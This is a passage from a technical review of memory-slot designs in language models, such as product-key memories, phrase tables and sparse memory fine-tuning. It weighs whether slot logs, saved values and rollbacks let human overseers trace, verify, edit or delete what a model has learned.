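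Zhao and Jones provide the most detailed published trace. They hid five codes in a long text and had their model, which writes to its slots as it reads, go through the text four times. They then asked it for the six-digit code for ID 8320. For each digit of the answer, they listed the 16 slots that the model read in two layers and the piece of text last written to each. The model gave the right code, 964876, but when it produced the first digit, only seven of the 16 slots came from the right place in the text. Others came from different codes or from unrelated phrases such as "a bottle of water". For most later digits, the right slots were a clear majority. Zhao and Jones attribute the correct answer to agreement across slots, which compensates for errors in individual ones.

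Zhao and Jones's trace is good evidence that a person can follow this kind of memory back to its source. It also shows why someone investigating an answer shouldn't treat a single slot in the log as the reason for it. But the trace covers only one case, and Zhao and Jones could mark the correct slots because the answer was already known. An overseer who doubts an answer usually has no marked slots to check against.

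With phrase tables, an overseer who logs the rows that were looked up also needs to log the gates, since a nearly closed gate leaves the rows almost unused. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gated result in the original Engram layer also passes through a short convolution, which mixes it with the results for the tokens just before. A row can therefore influence a token whose own lookup did not retrieve it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such layers in blocks 2 and 15, and an overseer would have to record the gates in both.

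How much a lookup matters can also depend on the layer where it happens. *MoME* (2026), which adds slots to every part of a language model, reports that the model used its memory most in the early and especially the late layers, and much less in the middle. A log that treats all reads equally would not show this difference.

None of the papers on sparse fine-tuning changes the logged slots to test whether they explain an answer. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* comes closest, by counting the slots that all wordings of a fact share. But the model may also use these slots for ordinary words that appear in every wording, such as "the". For a fact about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, the paper reports 477 shared slots, although training 25 slots was enough for the model to learn the answer.

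### Reading what a slot holds

No published study appears to decode the values in a large product-key memory. Berges and colleagues describe their evidence on factual accuracy as "high level", and their tests measure the whole model's answers. The best evidence about slot contents comes from related designs.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* makes the most encouraging claim, but about ordinary feed-forward layers. The obvious way to extend it to memory layers would be to multiply their values by the model's output matrix, as Geva and colleagues did with feed-forward values, and see which words score highest.

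A slot's value alone doesn't determine its effect, because a memory layer computes multipliers from each token's vector and applies them to its output. Suppose a slot's value starts with (2, −1). A token whose multipliers are 1 and 0 gets (2, 0) from this slot, while a token whose multipliers are 0 and 1 gets (0, −1). The same slot can therefore push the model in two unrelated directions. Berges and colleagues added the multipliers because they consistently improved results. The stored text of 2014 was also chosen for performance, but the multipliers made the slots harder to read.

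In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) at Apple designed a model with legibility as a goal. They argued that no person can interpret the query to a feed-forward layer in an ordinary transformer, because it mixes everything earlier layers have added. They therefore trained the feed-forward layers on the plain vector for each token, with no context, so that the token "Scott" produces the same query in every text. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 24 layers, there are only about three million possible queries, and a computer can calculate every response in advance.

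This gives an overseer a complete list of what the memory can return, which no other design since 2016 offers. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped the tokens by the keys they activated and found that the groups made sense to people, with punctuation marks, personal names and place names each falling together. They suggest that researchers could edit knowledge or suppress toxic output by altering particular keys, but didn't try it.

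The list reveals little about facts, though, because a title such as *Blade Runner* takes at least two tokens, and each token's response is the same whether or not the other is present. The link between the title and its director must involve the attention layers, which still use context. The model was also less accurate. With about 737 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM nearly closed this gap, but did so by moving some of the parameters back into a part that depends on context.

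Jaiswal and colleagues also measured what this memory contributes by scaling down its output. At half strength, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 36.1% to 10.9%. On Winogrande, a reasoning test, it fell only from 52.3% to 50.1%. They conclude that recall depends more on the memory than reasoning does. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Winogrande questions have two options and the model was barely better than guessing even at full strength.

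Other work measures which slots a text selects, which is easier than measuring what they contain. *MoME* tests whether a word selects more similar slots in two sentences when its meaning is the same than when its meaning differs. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* found that the slots specific to a fact often cluster at the edges of names. Both methods could help a person find candidate slots for a fact such as a drug's dose, but neither can show whether those slots hold the correct dose.

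Zhao and Jones label slots with the text that last changed them. This is more direct, but a label can be misleading because it describes only the latest write, while much of the slot's earlier content may remain. In their design, each write moves a slot part of the way towards a new target, by an amount that depends on the slot's read weight. At a weight of 0.25 with the gate fully open, one write moves the slot a quarter of the way.

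### Changing a slot and changing it back

Sparse fine-tuning limits how many slots training changes at each step, but not how many it changes in total. Gupta and colleagues changed at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each memory layer per step, or about 3%. But they trained for 11,250 steps, making three passes over 60,000 examples in batches of 16. If training had spread the changes evenly, it would have changed every slot about 350 times. They count 44 million memory parameters that may change over the whole run, compared with nine million for LoRA.

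They also suspect that their selection rule, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, kept choosing the same heavily used slots, which might explain why the model lost more factual knowledge with it than with TF-IDF. They didn't count how often each slot changed, and the other two papers on sparse fine-tuning don't report such counts.

A log of chosen slots can also miss changes. The method blocks the gradient for every slot outside the chosen set, but an optimiser can still change a slot whose gradient is zero. AdamW, which Gupta and colleagues used, carries momentum over from earlier steps and can shrink every weight slightly at each step. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* warns that these features interact with sparse updates "in unexpected ways", and its main results for the sparse method use a simpler optimiser. An overseer should compare the slot values before and after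 training, which is quick, instead of relying on the log.

Experiments with phrase tables show that confining a change to the memory isn't enough to protect other facts, and the choice of which slots to change evidently matters more. Cai and colleagues compared their editing method with plain training of the table. When they trained the rows for every token in a prompt, accuracy on unrelated facts fell by 20 points, although nothing outside the memory had changed. When they trained only the rows for the subject's name, it fell by less than two points, as it did with their own method.

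Memory edits performed less well on Cai and colleagues' second collection of facts. All three ways of editing the table lowered accuracy on unrelated facts by three to eight points, whereas fine-tuning and the four other methods raised it. The researchers do report that unrelated knowledge stayed largely intact over successive edits.

No one seems to have tested whether putting old slot values back into a memory layer with trained keys restores the old behaviour. None of the three fine-tuning papers includes such a test. The simplest case hardly needs one, because if an update changed 500 slots and nothing else, writing the saved values back gives exactly the original model.

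An update is harder to undo once later updates have changed the same slots. In the Meta experiment, training changed 500 of about a million slots for each of 1,000 facts. If it had picked slots at random, about 200 of the 500 slots changed for the first fact would have changed again by the end. The real overlap is probably larger, because similar facts tend to use similar slots. For example, if a shared slot holds 10, learning fact A might raise it to 12, and learning fact B, which needs 15, would then add 3. Restoring the saved 10 would undo both changes, while subtracting only A's change would leave 13, which is too low for B.

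*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) addresses the similar problem of revoking something a model learned before safety training. The paper argues against scalar task arithmetic, which subtracts a scaled copy of the original weight change, and reports support for a different correction in models of four sizes and two architectures. This is a reason to expect trouble with slots too, but nobody has measured how much.

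Subtraction works much better when a memory is a plain sum of its entries. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tested this on a store that a model fills while it reads. Each text contained five facts, which the model recalled with 82.5% accuracy. To erase one, the experimenters recalculated from the text what the model had written for that fact and subtracted it. Recall of the erased fact dropped to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the other four was 84.1%. The result held on texts four times as long.

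This is the clearest measured case of isolated deletion in a recent design, but it depends on recalculating the write from the text alone. In a memory layer, the change that a sentence causes also depends on what the model had learned before processing it, so recalculating the change would require recreating the model as it was then.

### One fact in two memories

The Meta team taught its model that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. The same example can illustrate what an overseer could do with each kind of memory. Suppose someone adds this fact to a 2016-style key-value network that already answers questions about television characters. They store the key "*Rising Damp*, cat's name" with the value "Vienna", and a reversed copy with the key "Vienna, cat in" and the value "*Rising Damp*".

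To check the fact, the overseer reads two lines. A search for "*Rising Damp*" also brings up everything else the memory holds about the series, including any contradictory entry. The check can also reveal side effects. Because the index fetches slots by shared words, a question about the city of Vienna will also fetch the entry about the cat. The overseer can then change "Vienna" to "Lisbon" and see whether the network's answer changes to match.

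Deleting the fact means removing both lines. Someone added it after training, so the network's weights hold no copy of it. The network may still name some other cat when asked, since softmax always returns something. The overseer can restore the fact by putting the two lines back, however many other facts people have added in the meantime.

The model learns the fact from a batch of paraphrases, which changes 500 slots in the memory layer, although 25 would have been enough. The paraphrases and the question have 169 slots in common. The overseer can list the 500 slots but can't find "Vienna" in any of them. The overseer also can't search for everything the model knows about *Rising Damp*, and so has to ask questions and may not think of the right ones.

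Saving the old values before changing the slots lets an overseer test what the change does. The 500 slots hold 1,024 numbers each, so the saved copy takes up about a megabyte at two bytes per number. If the model answers "Vienna" with the new values but not with the old ones, the change to those slots caused the new answer. Switching between the two sets of values takes almost no compute, and the overseer can ask any number of other questions with each set to look for side effects.

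Restoring the old values also removes the fact completely, if nothing has changed since. If the model has learned 999 other facts in the meantime, the overseer must either damage some of them or leave part of this one in place. Restoring only some of the 500 slots may not remove the fact at all, because the model could learn it with 25.

If the model had instead learned the cat's name in pretraining, the key-value network's designer could still find the line and delete it, but the overseer of the memory layer would have no saved values to restore. Setting the 169 shared slots to zero might remove the name, but it would also remove whatever else those slots contribute, and nobody has published a test of this on a memory layer. Information learned in pretraining is the more common case for someone checking what a deployed model has learned.

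### The case for slots and the case against

Several researchers who build these memories think the structure helps people understand or control a model. Zhao and Jones claim "inherent interpretability" for theirs because the model reads and writes its slots explicitly. Cai and colleagues call the phrase table "an editable knowledge interface". *Kathleen Remembers* presents erasure by subtraction as a building block for meeting legal duties to delete data. Gupta and colleagues and the Meta team focus mainly on forgetting, but a person correcting a model would also want the precise updates they aim for.

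The strongest argument in their favor is not spelled out in any of these papers. When training changes only the values in a single memory layer, the model reads the same slots for a given text before and after, because the queries and keys stay the same. If none of those slots changed, its output for that text is exactly the same. An overseer could record which slots the model reads for a list of critical prompts, such as questions about drug doses, and forbid training to change those slots. Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee that the outputs for chosen prompts will stay the same.

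The guarantee would exclude most text unless training changed only rarely used slots, which TF-IDF is meant to select. If a model used its million slots evenly and training changed 500 of them, a single token would have a 6% chance of reading at least one changed slot, and a 64-token passage would have a 98% chance. With several memory layers, as in Gupta and colleagues' model, a change in an early layer can also alter the queries in later ones and make the same text read different slots.

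No one in this literature explicitly argues against relying on slots, but the papers' own results provide most of the evidence for that argument. A log of 500 changed slots can be accurate while the model still uses an old version of a fact from another layer. Verga and colleagues ran into this problem with their fact memory. An overseer who saw only the memory would have thought the correction had worked.

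Numbered slots may also encourage people to skip the tests they would run on an ordinary model. Someone who changes a dense layer tests widely because the change might have affected anything, but may see no need to do so after changing a single slot, even though that slot could serve dozens of other facts. Whether people really become less careful is unknown, because nobody has tested how well human overseers find or fix errors with a slot log compared with questioning the model.

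Rolling back a whole update doesn't require slots either, since anyone can keep a copy of an ordinary model and return to it. LoRA's matrices can stay separate from the original weights, so removing them restores the original model. The same is true of the added memory in Gupta and colleagues' best-preserving version. Slots would be more useful to overseers if they let them remove one bad lesson from among a thousand good ones. A key-value network could do that in 2016 with a list of film facts, but researchers have yet to try it on a trained memory layer.
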